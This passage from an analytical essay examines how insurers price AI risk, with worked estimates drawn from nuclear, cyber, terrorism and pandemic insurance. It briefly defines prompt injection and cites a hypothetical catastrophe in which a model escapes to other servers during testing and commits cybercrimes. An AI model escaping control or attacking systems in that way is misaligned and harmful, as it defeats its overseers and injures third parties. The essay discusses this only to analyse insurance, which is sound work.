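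Cyber insurers are partly responsible for not knowing which safeguards work. Schwarcz and Wolff explain that insurers often supply the lawyers who oversee investigations, and that these lawyers sometimes don't want anyone to record or share which safeguards were in place. An insurer may therefore pay a claim without learning what would have prevented it. This secrecy can still make financial sense, because a smaller settlement saves the insurer money now, while knowing which safeguards work would help it years later and would also help its rivals.

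Suppose an AI agent wires $3 million to a fraudster, and its developer finds that engineers had reported the weakness twice. An underwriter would learn more from that finding than from any questionnaire, but it is also the evidence the victim's lawyer would most want to use in court. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim. Unless the law protects such reports from use in court, an insurer that does this could be collecting evidence against its own client and increasing the amount it has to pay.

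### What disclosure laws change

Laws can make companies disclose some of what they would rather keep quiet. Schwarcz and Wolff note that most early cyber policies covered only breaches of personal data, because state laws made companies report those breaches, which gave insurers figures to work from. Companies didn't have to report most ransomware or espionage, and usually chose not to. In 2022 Congress passed a broader reporting law for critical infrastructure, but it hadn't taken effect when Schwarcz and Wolff wrote in October 2025. They think the law could have come 20 years earlier if regulators hadn't expected insurers to gather the data.

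California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), signed in September 2025, applies that lesson to AI. Large frontier developers must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and release a report with each new model. They must also report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days and send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law protects employees who report serious dangers and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

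The law helps insurers somewhat, because an underwriter can check whether a developer follows its published safety framework, and a whistleblower may reveal what a questionnaire missed. But the incident reports go to the state and are exempt from California's public records law, so an insurer will see only anonymised summaries unless it requires a copy of each report as a condition of cover. The law also covers only very serious events at a handful of companies, so it won't produce data on the thousands of small incidents that an insurer would need to price cover for a retailer's chatbot. The maximum penalty for a violation is $1 million, less than 0.001% of the money Anthropic has on hand.

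Schwarcz and Wolff still prefer this approach to heavier liability, because they expect heavier liability would lead insurers to help clients avoid lawsuits more than accidents. Trout is more hopeful about liability insurance, at least for catastrophic risks under a carefully designed mandate. The two positions are compatible on disclosure, since an insurer with a strong reason to price accurately would have even more use for the reports.

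### When developers misjudge their own risk

All of this assumes that developers know how risky they are. They know more than insurers, but some of their beliefs may be wrong. Trout expects overconfidence to be common in a young industry with many venture-backed founders. An overconfident developer would accept a large deductible, so an insurer using Rothschild and Stiglitz's method would mistake that developer for a careful one.

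METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report in May and judged that it didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risks from automated research. Part of the case rested on a staff survey, and METR thought the sample size, the wording and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers made the results weak evidence. The report also relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic hadn't published, such as internal test suites and monitoring, though METR had seen some of it through other collaborations.

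Brinsa reports that in informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR estimated that the company's overall progress was only about 2 times faster. The two figures measure different things, because a researcher who prepares experiments 12 times faster may still have to wait for computers to run them. An underwriter who interviewed the staff and took their figure as a measure of the company's overall progress would be badly misled. The staff also disagreed about how much of their speed-up was due to AI.

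More access doesn't necessarily settle such questions. As METR received more detailed information, it changed its mind several times about what might slow Anthropic down. METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to put it together. An insurer that obtained the full report would have to choose among those interpretations before it could set a premium.

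## How well insurers have priced new hazards before

Trout reviewed how insurers have priced four poorly understood risks (nuclear accidents, cyberattacks, terrorism and pandemics). Trout concluded that insurers price a risk competently once they recognise it, even if they are very unsure how likely it is, but fail badly on risks they haven't thought of. That would be encouraging for AI, since insurers now know it can cause losses. Trout did the research before joining AIUC, which didn't fund it, but the conclusion helps the company's case.

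| Hazard | What insurers believed | What they sold | What happened | What they did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accidents | Serious accidents were unlikely but possible | Separate cover with low limits | An accident wrecked one US reactor in 1979 | Kept selling and raised some limits |
| Cyberattacks | Losses were uncertain but manageable | Separate policies with many exclusions | Healthy profits, then a surge in ransomware | Raised premiums and demanded better security |
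| Terrorism | Losses were too small to charge for | Free cover within ordinary commercial policies | The attacks of September 11, 2001 | Withdrew cover or raised prices steeply |
| Pandemics | Life insurers expected them, but many property insurers thought they had excluded them | Life cover priced for epidemics, and business cover that wasn't | COVID-19 | Property insurers disputed claims, and some lost in court |

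### Where the nuclear estimates come from

In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) calls insurers' pricing of nuclear risk "remarkably accurate at least as early as the 1970s". Trout's most striking evidence is that premiums implied about one serious accident every 400 reactor-years, while the *Reactor Safety Study*, a 1975 US government report, estimated one every 20,000. A reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year.

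The 1-in-400 figure actually comes from premiums charged in 1981, two years after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Chernick, Fairley and colleagues (1981), in *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool*, inferred it for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) by working backwards from the price:

Probability = (premium × share left for claims × share of claims from major accidents) ÷ cost of a major accident

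American Nuclear Insurers charged an average of $380,000 per reactor for liability cover. Chernick and colleagues assumed that 70% of this was available for claims, that major accidents would account for 99% of claims, and that each would cost the insurers $73 million to $93 million. These figures imply a major-accident rate between 1 in 353 and 1 in 277. A similar calculation for damage to the reactors gave 1 in 571 to 1 in 327. After adjusting for investment income and refunds, they settled on about 1 in 400, with extremes of 1 in 750 and 1 in 200. Several of their inputs, including the 99%, came from Three Mile Island, so the estimate partly depends on the accident that seems to confirm it.

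The insurers' figure and the government's also describe different events. Chernick and colleagues wanted to know how often an accident would close a reactor for good and leave it unusually contaminated. The *Reactor Safety Study*'s 1 in 20,000 was for a core melt, and the study assumed that accidents causing major damage to a reactor were much more common. The fiftyfold gap therefore exaggerates the disagreement, but the disagreement was real. Even if every core melt had cost the insurers their full $160 million limit, the study's rate would have justified a liability premium of only about $12,700.

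*Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island* (Wood, 1981) offers a fairer test, based on 1973 premiums that Herbert Denenberg, a former Pennsylvania insurance commissioner, analysed for a licensing hearing on the Three Mile Island plant. Insurers charged $1,625 for each million dollars of liability cover between $20 million and $40 million. About 58% of the premium was available for claims, so insurers would break even if losses reached that level once in 1,060 reactor-years.

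| Basis of the estimate | Kind of accident | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 premiums | $20 million to $40 million of damage to outsiders | 1 in 1,060 |
| 1973 premiums | Over $40 million of damage to outsiders | 1 in 1,700 |
| *Reactor Safety Study*, 1975 | $25 million of damage to outsiders | 1 in 33,000 |
| *Reactor Safety Study*, 1975 | Core melt | 1 in 20,000 |
| 1981 premiums | Permanent closure with extra contamination | 1 in 400 |
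| US record to early 1981 | Permanent closure with extra contamination | 1 in 517 |

Three Mile Island led to $25 million in settlements after about 500 reactor-years of American experience. By that record, insurers in 1973 were too optimistic by a factor of about two, and the government's study was too optimistic by a factor of 66. Trout is right that the insurers' estimate was closer, but they still charged too little.

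### How much one accident can prove

The American record contained one accident of the relevant kind, Three Mile Island. If the true rate were 1 in 400 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one such accident in 517 reactor-years would be 73%. At 1 in 1,700 it would be 26%, and at 1 in 20,000 it would be under 3%. The accident is therefore good evidence against the government's figure, but it can't show whether the insurers' estimates were right to within a factor of four.

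The premium behind the implied 1 in 1,700 may have been the least that insurers would accept for any risk, however remote, rather than an estimate of this one. The general manager of the nuclear pools said that no company would tie up its resources for less than $1,000 per million dollars of cover, which was exactly the 1973 price for cover above $40 million.

A later calculation shows how misleading it can be to infer accident risk from premiums. Dubin and Rothwell (1987), in *Preparing for the Improbable*, started from an average liability premium of $800,000, allowed 60% for administration and assumed that a serious release would cost insurers $35 million. Those figures implied a 0.9% chance of a serious release at each reactor every year, or nearly one release a year across about 100 reactors. Serious releases were far rarer than that. Dubin and Rothwell concluded that insurers feared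 accidents far more than regulators did, or that the insurance was extremely expensive to run, or both. The insurers also returned part of their premiums after ten years if claims were low. In 1983 they refunded 37% of the premiums collected in 1973, so the original premium had overstated the final price.

Insurance for damage to the reactors themselves looks underpriced in hindsight. From 1957 to 1979 the commercial property pool collected $242 million in premiums, according to Chernick and colleagues. Three Mile Island was expected to cost the pool $300 million, its full limit, so one claim exceeded 22 years of premiums, before counting investment income. That could still be bad luck, but it doesn't suggest that the insurers had been charging too much.

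Trout cites an NRC memo, Taylor (1992), *Status Report on Changes in the Probability of a Core Damage Accident*, as evidence that the insurers were more accurate. NRC staff estimated how likely each recorded incident had been to damage a reactor's core, and added up the probabilities for each year. The totals fell sharply after the 1970s, but nearly all of the 1979 total came from Three Mile Island, so citing the memo partly counts the same evidence twice. Taylor trusts the downward trend but warns that the absolute frequencies have "large uncertainties".

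According to NRC (1983), the nuclear industry's own safety institute thought an earlier study of this type had overestimated severe core damage by a factor of thirty. But the institute lowered its own estimate by giving credit for safety improvements made after Three Mile Island, and by counting additional years of operation without adding the near-accidents from those years.

### Cyber insurance before the ransomware surge

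The WannaCry and NotPetya malware attacks spread around the world in 2017 and cost insurers about $60 million and $3 billion respectively. American cyber insurers still had a loss ratio of 32.4% that year, lower than in the years before, and premiums stayed stable until 2019. Trout infers that insurers had successfully allowed for such attacks.

NotPetya is weaker evidence than it looks about how well insurers priced cyber insurance, because much of the cost fell outside cyber policies. The drug company Merck alone claimed $1.4 billion under its property policies. The attack showed those insurers that they could face cyber claims under policies that neither explicitly covered nor excluded them, which is known as silent cover.

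A low loss ratio doesn't prove a price is accurate, either. Trout says insurers usually aim for 40% to 60%, and that less than 40% suggests overpricing. By that standard cyber cover was too expensive in 2017, unless insurers were rightly saving for a worse year. An ordinary year's loss ratio can't settle this, because it doesn't depend on how often catastrophes happen. Suppose claims use 35% of premiums in an ordinary year, and a catastrophe costs another five years' premiums. The long-run loss ratio is 60% if the catastrophe comes once in 20 years, but 135% if it comes once in five, which means insurers are losing heavily.

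Cyber insurers haven't yet faced an event that would settle whether they have priced the risk well. Trout cites an estimate that a once-in-250-years cyber loss in the United States would be $30 billion, ten times the insured cost of NotPetya. Sharkey and Abraham, in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, value the American cyber insurance market at $16.5 billion, so such a loss would use up nearly two years of premiums.

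Results also varied between insurers. Trout looked at the surplus lines companies that write the largest and most complex cyber policies. Between 2015 and 2017, only about 5% of them had loss ratios above 100%. Those insurers rarely went beyond 130% and usually recovered within two years. Few insurers therefore made disastrous mistakes, but the worst still paid out more than three times as much of each premium dollar as the market average for 2017. Some of that gap is luck. An insurer with $2 million in cyber premiums and one $3 million claim has a loss ratio of 150% even if it priced every policy perfectly.

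### Did insurers misprice ransomware?

Ransomware attackers lock a victim's files and demand payment to release them. Cyber loss ratios rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, and insurers raised premiums steeply in response.

Trout attributes the surge mainly to COVID-19. Companies sent staff home before their IT departments had secured remote work, and criminals exploited people's fears, for instance by faking public health notices. Loss ratios and premiums have since returned to pre-pandemic levels, which Trout takes as further support. On this view, cyber insurers had priced cyberattacks well enough but overlooked pandemics.

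In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) instead see a failure to predict ransomware, and date the surge to 2019 and 2020. If the surge began in 2019, the pandemic can't have started it, though it could have made it much worse. They also point out that attackers change tactics as their targets improve their defences. Cyber insurers have to allow for sudden changes in criminals' methods as one of their main risks.

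The recovery fits both explanations. After the surge, insurers began to require multi-factor authentication and software that monitors each device for intruders. These measures would have cut claims whether or not the pandemic had caused the surge. Remote work also remained common after lockdowns ended, so better security probably explains part of the return to normal loss ratios.

Trout's explanation seems right about part of the surge, but it doesn't excuse the insurers. They had knowingly sold cover for ransomware, and their prices were adequate only while working habits and criminal methods stayed roughly the same. Shostack + Friends Blog makes the harsher claim that insurers consistently mispriced cyber cover while they were learning, often draining their reserves. That claim fits 2020 and 2021 better than the profitable years before.

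### Terrorism cover before and after 2001

Before September 2001, American insurers typically covered terrorism in standard commercial policies without a separate charge. They continued to do so even after attacks in the United States and elsewhere had cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The September 11 attacks then caused about $80 billion of damage. Insurers paid $32.5 billion of that, more than they had paid for any previous event.

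After the September 11 attacks, insurers and reinsurers soon excluded terrorism or charged far more for it. Chicago's O'Hare Airport had to pay over 275 times as much for each dollar of cover. The danger to the airport surely hadn't grown 275-fold, so the old price must have been much too low, the new one much too high, or both. Insurers had also lost a great deal of capital, and they raised prices and cut cover even for risks unrelated to terrorism.

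Banks often require insurance before they lend, so the lack of terrorism cover held up construction projects and disrupted aviation. Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, which made insurers offer it and committed the government to sharing very large losses. Specialist firms now sell models of terrorism risk. According to Trout, underwriters have little confidence in these models but consider them better than nothing.

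Trout classes the attacks as a risk that insurers completely failed to foresee. That is true of their scale, but insurers knew about terrorism. Terrorists had bombed the World Trade Center in 1993, and that same year the British government backed a reinsurer, Pool Re, because insurers had been withdrawing terrorism cover after IRA bombings. American insurers could have learned from either event that one attack might produce very large claims.

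### Pandemics and the policies that overlooked them

Life insurers had planned for pandemics before COVID-19. They used records of past epidemics and epidemiological models to estimate how many extra people might die, and European rules required them to hold capital against such an event. Trout reports that they came through COVID-19 fairly well. They had some luck, because the disease mostly killed older people, who are less likely to have large policies. A pandemic that killed as many people, but mostly working-age adults, would cost insurers more.

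Property insurers did worse, particularly on business interruption cover, which replaces income when a company has to close. They hadn't foreseen long lockdowns or the supply failures that followed. Many also thought their policies excluded pandemics, but the wording was unclear and courts ruled against them. These insurers had charged nothing for a risk they ended up covering, even though they had recognised it and tried to exclude it.

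Many other institutions were equally surprised, and Trout reasonably doubts that insurers did worse than governments or markets. But the insurance industry already had pandemic models. That knowledge apparently didn't reach the people writing business interruption policies, even though some companies sell both life and property cover.

### Do insurers fail only on unrecognised risks?

Trout's conclusion depends on which risks count as recognised by insurers, and the losses can influence that classification. Ransomware was a recognised risk, but when its losses rose, Trout counted the excess as an unrecognised pandemic risk. Terrorism was also familiar, but Trout classes the 2001 attacks as unrecognised because of their size. If a hazard counts as unrecognised whenever its losses are surprisingly large, the recognised hazards will always look well priced.

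Insurers' record would have looked worse if other cases had been included. AIG and the bond insurers modelled mortgage defaults, and American liability insurers had long experience of lawsuits before the crisis of the 1980s. All of them recognised the risk but misjudged its size or how many losses would occur at once.

Liability caps and exclusions also protect insurers' results. When Congress capped liability for a nuclear accident at $560 million in 1957, private insurers covered only $60 million and the government covered the rest. Private insurers had $140 million available by the time of Three Mile Island, according to the NRC. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts private insurers' share at $500 million today, of a total of more than $16 billion. Trout says the insurers' maximum, adjusted for inflation, is not much higher than in 1957.

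We can learn little about the worst accidents from nuclear premiums. Devanney, in the blog post *The Probability of Exceeding the NRA Insurance Cap*, counts one release the size of Chernobyl's in about 22,500 reactor-years of operation worldwide. An American insurer would owe no more for such a release than for a much smaller one that reached the policy limit.

Cyber insurers similarly exclude many attacks by foreign states and many on critical infrastructure, and they set low limits on cover for other catastrophes. Losses from the SolarWinds hack of 2020, in which intruders reached many organisations through one supplier's software, were largely uninsured. Trout acknowledges that careful policy terms explain part of cyber insurers' profits. The insurers' loss ratios measure how well they priced the losses they agreed to pay, which may be a small part of the total harm.

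The four cases do support the narrower conclusion that insurers usually survive their mistakes and keep selling cover when they name a risk, charge for it separately and limit what they owe. A large loss can drive them out of the market when cover is free or its wording is unclear. But this doesn't mean that the premium for a recognised risk is close to the expected loss.

### A sound total can hide unfair prices

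Even if insurers collect the right total, they may charge individual policyholders the wrong amounts. Suppose a careful firm and a careless firm of the same size each pay $100,000 for cyber cover, but the careful firm's expected loss is $20,000 and the careless firm's is $100,000. The insurer expects to pay out $120,000 of the $200,000 it collects, a healthy loss ratio of 60%. But the careful firm pays five times its expected loss, while the careless firm's premium covers only its expected loss, leaving nothing for the insurer's expenses or capital. Someone who compared only the premiums would wrongly conclude that the two firms were equally risky.

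This probably happens often in cyber insurance, where insurers price mainly by revenue and industry. Schwarcz and Wolff think such crude prices may still keep insurers solvent. Trout concedes that good overall results are weak evidence that individual prices are accurate, but argues that crude premiums still do some good because they rise as a company grows or uses a technology more widely, which can discourage it from expanding a dangerous activity too fast. That argument holds only if premiums are about right in total, including the cost of rare disasters.

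Nuclear insurers seem to do better at individual pricing. In the 1980s, their engineers' ratings could cut a reactor's premium by up to 20% or raise it by up to 30%. Trout reports that the ratings correlate with the NRC's assessments and with a safety index that the industry normally keeps private. But the largest differences in liability premiums, which ranged from $273,000 to $750,000 in 1981, came from a reactor's size and from the population and property nearby. These affect an accident's cost more than its likelihood, so the safest reactor in the country could have had the highest premium if it stood close to a large city.

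### What AI has in common with each hazard

Frontier developers are most like nuclear operators. There are few of them, they have produced few claims, and their worst accidents could be enormous. Trout argues that AI should be easier to assess, because testers can cheaply attack a live AI system but not a reactor. But a developer may release several new models within one policy year, while reactors change slowly. Taylor describes improvements to backup cooling, emergency procedures and operator training that took years to spread through American plants. An accident at one reactor also leaves the others physically undamaged, whereas a flaw in one AI model can affect every company that uses it. The law settled who would pay for a nuclear accident, and how much, before most American reactors were built.

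Cyber insurance is a closer match for the many firms that use AI, since both technologies change fast and depend on a few large suppliers. Sharkey and Abraham expect AI cover to grow as cyber cover did. CSIS notes that the cyber market took about 20 years to mature and never developed good ways to verify clients' security. Schwarcz and Wolff argue that insurers have less chance to build expertise in AI losses because these are spread across many types of policy. But many AI failures are accidents, not attempts to evade an insurer's controls. Errors such as a chatbot misquoting prices may therefore be easier to predict than cyberattacks, as long as the system and its uses stay the same.

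Silent AI cover resembles terrorism cover before 2001, and the early losses have again been small compared with what insurers could absorb. But this time some insurers have started writing exclusions before a disaster, which reduces their potential losses and gives their clients time to look for other cover. The insurers that haven't added exclusions could still withdraw cover all at once, as Trout and colleagues warn.

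COVID-19 may be the best guide to where insurers will go wrong on AI. An insurer can employ specialists who carefully price cover for AI agents and still overlook the AI losses in its property or directors' liability policies, just as life insurers' pandemic models did not help with pricing business interruption cover. Insurers that exclude AI also won't know how much risk they have removed until courts interpret phrases such as "arising out of", after the losses have happened.

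## What a price, a limit or an exclusion says about safety

Chernick and colleagues used nuclear premiums to infer the accident rate that insurers seemed to expect. An outsider could try the same with an AI developer's premium, but the result would be the chance of an insured payout, which can be far lower than the chance that the developer's systems hurt somebody.

### From a harm to a payout

A liability insurer pays compensation for harm caused by an AI system only if the victim notices the harm, traces it to the policyholder and makes a claim. A court must then find the policyholder liable, or the policyholder must settle because it fears that a court will. The policy must also cover that kind of harm. The main exception is legal costs, which the insurer may have to pay even when the claim fails.

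Many harms never lead to liability. Under American negligence law, a victim has to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, expects courts to interpret reasonable care narrowly. When a driver hits someone, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk or needed such a large car. Similarly, a developer that ran the usual tests before releasing a model would probably not be liable if a criminal got past its safeguards and used it to run a huge scam, even if the developer's engineers knew the safeguards were weak.

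Evidence is another obstacle. According to The ALI Adviser's *Insurability and Liability for AI Caused Harms*, many legal scholars think victims will ordinarily be unable to prove negligence or a product defect, because nobody can see how an AI system reached its decision. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) likewise argues that gaps in the evidence systematically disadvantage claimants. Developers do sometimes pay a great deal, as Anthropic did in its copyright settlement, but that dispute was over how the company had obtained books, not what its model had done.

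Contracts can also move a loss from one company's insurer to another's. CSIS reports that OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability to a customer at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A customer that paid $200,000 in that period and lost $30 million because of a faulty model could usually recover no more than $200,000, although OpenAI makes an exception for intellectual property claims. The customer or its insurer would bear the rest. Someone who was harmed by the model but never agreed to those terms could still sue OpenAI for the full amount.

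A change in the law can alter a premium without making anyone safer. In comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), Weil and Arnold warn that insurance would stop tracking risk if AI companies weren't liable for the harm they caused. Requiring the companies to buy insurance wouldn't fix this, because insurers would have no claims to pay.

### Working backwards from a premium

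A $500 million limit costs $40 million a year at a rate on line of 8%, the middle of the range Trout expected for catastrophe cover at frontier developers. If the insurer expects to pay out half of that premium, its average payout is $20 million a year. If any covered loss would use up the whole limit, the implied chance of a payout is $20 million ÷ $500 million, or 4% a year.

To get from there to the chance of a harm large enough to exhaust the limit, an outsider has to divide by the share of such harms that lead to a payout:

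Chance of harm = (rate on line × share of premium expected to go on claims) ÷ (chance of liability × share of harms covered)

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Premium | $40 million | $40 million |
| Implied chance of a payout | 4% | 4% |
| Chance that a harm leads to liability | 40% | 80% |
| Share of harms the policy covers | 50% | 100% |
| Implied chance of a harm | 20% | 5% |

The two developers pay the same premium for the same limit, but A is four times as dangerous as B. If both had a 10% chance of causing such a harm, A's premium would be $20 million and B's would be $80 million. B would look much more dangerous only because its victims were more likely to be paid.

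The formula assumes that exclusions are unrelated to liability. If A's policy mainly excludes the harms victims could most easily prove in court, fewer than one harm in five leads to a payout, and the implied chance of harm is above 20%.

The 4% is uncertain too, because outsiders rarely know what share of a premium the insurer expects to pay out in claims. Trout's usual target of 40% to 60% of the premium implies a 3.2% to 4.8% chance of a payout. In the 1993 surveys, the underwriters who faced the most ambiguous risks charged an average of 3.2 times the expected loss. At that multiple, a $40 million premium implies a 2.5% chance. In a soft market, an insurer might accept expected claims of 120% of its premium, which would imply a 9.6% chance.

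With that range, A's chance of causing harm could be from 12.5% to 48%, and B's from about 3% to 12%. Two developers paying the same price could therefore be about equally dangerous if one has a cautious insurer and weak legal exposure, and the other has a cheap insurer and strong legal exposure.

### What a higher or lower price can mean

A developer may pay more for insurance because its systems are hard to assess. Weil describes the surcharge for ambiguity as "a tax on opacity and misalignment", and hopes it will push developers to be more open. But a secretive developer with a safe model could pay more than an open one with a somewhat dangerous model.

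A developer's wealth can also raise the price of its insurance. Trout notes that courts in many places, including the United States, consider a defendant's insurance when they set damages, so two developers could release equally dangerous models and face very different awards.

A falling price is just as hard to interpret, because an insurer can reduce payouts by preventing harm or by making claims harder to win. Suppose better lawyers cut the chance that a harm leads to liability from 40% to 20%. A's premium would fall from $40 million to $20 million, even though its systems would still hurt as many people. Trout calls this the most severe way for regulation by insurance to fail. Under negligence law, an insurer that covers the whole industry might prefer low safety standards, because courts tend to judge a company against common practice. If no developer takes a precaution, a victim will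 struggle to show that leaving it out was unreasonable.

Prices are even harder to interpret across different kinds of insurance. Premiums for technology errors and omissions cover typically run from 0.3% to 3% of the limit, about six times the usual range for cyber cover. But the policies pay for different losses and have different deductibles, so the difference in premiums doesn't mean software mistakes are six times as harmful as hacking.

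Quotes from one insurer to two developers, in the same month and for the same terms, would be much more informative. A soft market would lower both quotes, so most of the difference between them would come from how dangerous, legally exposed and open each developer is. Insurers and their clients usually keep such quotes private.

### Premiums based on size and sector

Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers will price differences in safety. They expect AI premiums to follow a company's size and industry, as cyber premiums do. Most insurers lack the experts to assess an AI system, and an insurer trying to win customers in a fast-growing market has little reason to hire them. In a second article, Schwarcz and Wolff allow for exceptions such as self-driving cars, whose crashes are hard to hide and may be frequent enough for insurers to model.

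Suppose two software companies each have $1 billion in annual revenue and pay 1% of it, or $10 million, for cover. One spends $3 million a year on safety, which reduces its expected claims from $6 million to $2 million. Its premium is still $10 million, so the insurer keeps the $4 million saving.

Trout, who works for AIUC, replies that such premiums can still reduce harm. Drivers can have fewer accidents by driving more carefully or by driving less, and a premium that ignores care can still discourage people from driving as much. If one of the software companies doubled its revenue by selling agents to many more customers, its premium would rise by $10 million, so expanding would be profitable only if the extra business earned more than that after other costs. Trout thinks this restraint on growth is valuable because AI companies are racing for market share.

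Trout also points out that insurers can set conditions for coverage as well as prices. An insurer could refuse to cover an AI vendor that lacked protection against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads. Cyber insurers eventually agreed on a few such conditions, so AI insurers might too. But if every client has to meet the same condition, the premium still doesn't show which clients are careful.

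Schwarcz and Wolff are right that an outsider can learn almost nothing about how careful a company is from a premium based on its size and sector. Trout's reply is about a separate question, whether the premium can restrain the company, and it succeeds only where the insurer measures the activity that creates the danger. Revenue is a poor measure of that activity for frontier developers, because they can use a powerful model internally, or publish its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for anyone to download, without earning anything from it. In one of Trout's examples of a catastrophe, a model escapes to other servers during testing and commits major cybercrimes, and a premium based on revenue wouldn't have risen before that happened.

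Weil suggests basing premiums on the computing power used to train a model, its safety test results, and how widely the developer deploys it. A new frontier training run or a release of weights would make the insurer reassess the policy. Those would be better points for insurance to slow a developer down. The test results could also reveal something about how careful the developer is, if insurers learned to price from them.

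### The limit

A policy limit depends on how much cover the buyer wants and how much capital insurers will commit, so it doesn't show how much damage an insurer thinks a system could do. CSIS notes that a single large corporation can buy several billion dollars of cover in established lines such as property insurance, far more than a frontier developer can get for AI risks. Whether or not a frontier model is safe, insurers can't estimate the losses it might cause or balance them against thousands of similar risks elsewhere, as they can with the cost of rebuilding a factory.

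High limits suggest closer scrutiny. Industry insiders told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention. But several insurers often share a large limit. If six insurers take $50 million each, each may have examined the risk less closely than the $300 million total suggests.

Insurers often sell a large limit in layers, and the price of each layer is more informative than the total price. Suppose the $500 million policy has a first layer of $100 million and a second of $400 million, each costing $20 million. If half of each premium is expected payout and any loss that reaches a layer uses up all of it, the insurers expect losses to reach the first layer in 10% of years and the second in 2.5%. The total premium is still $40 million, but the chance of a payout is 10% rather than 4%, because most payouts are for smaller losses.

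Even layered prices reveal nothing about losses above the top of the cover.

### Exclusions

Excluding a harm usually lowers the premium. If B's insurer excluded harms that account for half of the policy's expected payout, the premium could fall from $40 million to $20 million. Someone who saw the new price but not the exclusion would think B had become safer.

An exclusion is also not necessarily a warning about safety, though exclusions are common. CSIS reports that state regulators approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI from corporate policies. It also describes a table from the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, that shows how eight lines of business insurance treat 14 kinds of AI risk. Of the 112 combinations, 90 are excluded, 9 have limited cover and 13 are covered.

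Those figures exaggerate insurers' alarm about AI. Most business policies cover a few kinds of loss and leave the rest to other policies. Discrimination by a hiring algorithm, for example, belongs under employment practices insurance, so insurers aren't judging algorithms when they leave it out of cyber and product liability policies. They would probably exclude many of the 90 combinations even if a person had caused the loss. The AI risks that CSIS says no line covers are more worrying.

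Exclusions can also follow publicity. In the 1990s, many people predicted disaster from the Y2K bug, a fault in how older computers stored dates. Trout describes how insurers excluded Y2K losses and pressed clients to fix their systems. The year 2000 then began with few serious failures, either because people had exaggerated the danger or because the repairs worked, and the exclusions were consistent with both explanations.

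An exclusion is better evidence of danger when it is narrow and the insurer has studied the risk. If an insurer tests a developer's agents and then covers everything except unauthorised payments, it has probably found a problem with payments, or at least failed to rule one out. A clause that excludes every use of AI doesn't point to any specific problem. The reinsurance broker Lockton Re said in February 2026 that general liability insurers don't model or price AI risks, so their exclusions can't reflect an estimate of the danger.

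### A refusal to insure

An insurer may refuse cover because the risk is high, because it can't tell how high the risk is, because it lacks spare capital, or for reasons unrelated to any of these. In 2012, American and European sanctions cut off liability insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil, though the ships were no more likely to spill their cargo than before. In March 2026, insurers withdrew war-risk cover for the Strait of Hormuz when Iran was using missiles, drones and mines to close it. CSIS uses both cases to show how much trade depends on insurance, but only the second refusal was evidence of danger.

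A shortage of capital can prevent a sale even when a claim is unlikely. An insurer with $2 billion of surplus capital that can put no more than 10% of it behind any one risk has a limit of $200 million. It would have to refuse a $500 million policy, even to a developer with a one-in-a-million chance of a claim.

A refusal is weaker evidence that a developer is dangerous when insurers also refuse applicants because they lack the capital to cover them. Suppose half of all developers are dangerous, and insurers who examine them reject 10% of the dangerous ones and 5% of the safe ones. A refused developer then has a 67% chance of being dangerous, up from 50%. If insurers also turn away half of all applicants at random for lack of capital, that chance is only 51%.

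An outsider could learn more by finding out what the insurer would have accepted. If it refuses $500 million of cover but offers $50 million at a low rate, it probably lacks the capital for the larger amount. If it agrees to sell after seeing more test results, it had refused because it was uncertain about the risk. If several insurers with plenty of capital have tested the system and won't sell even $5 million of cover, the most likely reason is the system itself.

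The insurance industry's usual test of insurability is similarly ambiguous. The actuary Baruch Berliner's framework has nine criteria, and CSIS reports that the Geneva Association judged generative AI to fail the criteria for maximum possible loss, average loss, and how much insurers know compared with their clients. The first two concern the size of the harm, but AI fails them partly because that size is so hard to predict. CSIS lists AI losses from 812 Canadian dollars, in the Air Canada chatbot case, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion. It attributes them all to systems that confidently generate false content, but Anthropic's was a copyright settlement. Mixing such different events makes the average loss look even less stable than it is.

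Sharkey and Abraham think worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated. If they are right, many of today's refusals to insure AI reflect a young market and will disappear as that market grows, even if AI gets no safer.

### Being insured

On the figures above, learning that an insurer has accepted a developer lowers the probability that the developer is dangerous from 50% to 49%, because insurers accept nearly all the dangerous developers they have the capacity to cover. A policy is useful evidence of safety only if the insurer would have rejected a dangerous applicant or charged it much more.

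For most companies that use AI, nobody has made that judgment, because their policies neither explicitly cover nor exclude AI risks. An underwriter may never have asked about their AI agents.

A developer can also insure itself through a captive, an insurance subsidiary that covers its parent company. According to CSIS, OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered using one, and Microsoft, Meta and Google already do for some risks. The money stays within the group, so the policy alone doesn't show that an outsider accepted any risk. The policy would be better evidence if the captive had passed a good share of the risk to reinsurers that examined the developer's systems.

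Finally, a policy may not pay when the developer needs it. According to the Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times, David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, raised this possibility about a voluntary industry safety agreement. He thought an insurer could in some circumstances use a company's internal report of a safety problem, made under the agreement, to deny cover to the company's directors. That threat might make directors fix problems sooner, or make employees less willing to write them down.

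### Harms outside the price

Some of the worst things AI could do would hardly affect a premium, even if insurers knew exactly how likely they were.

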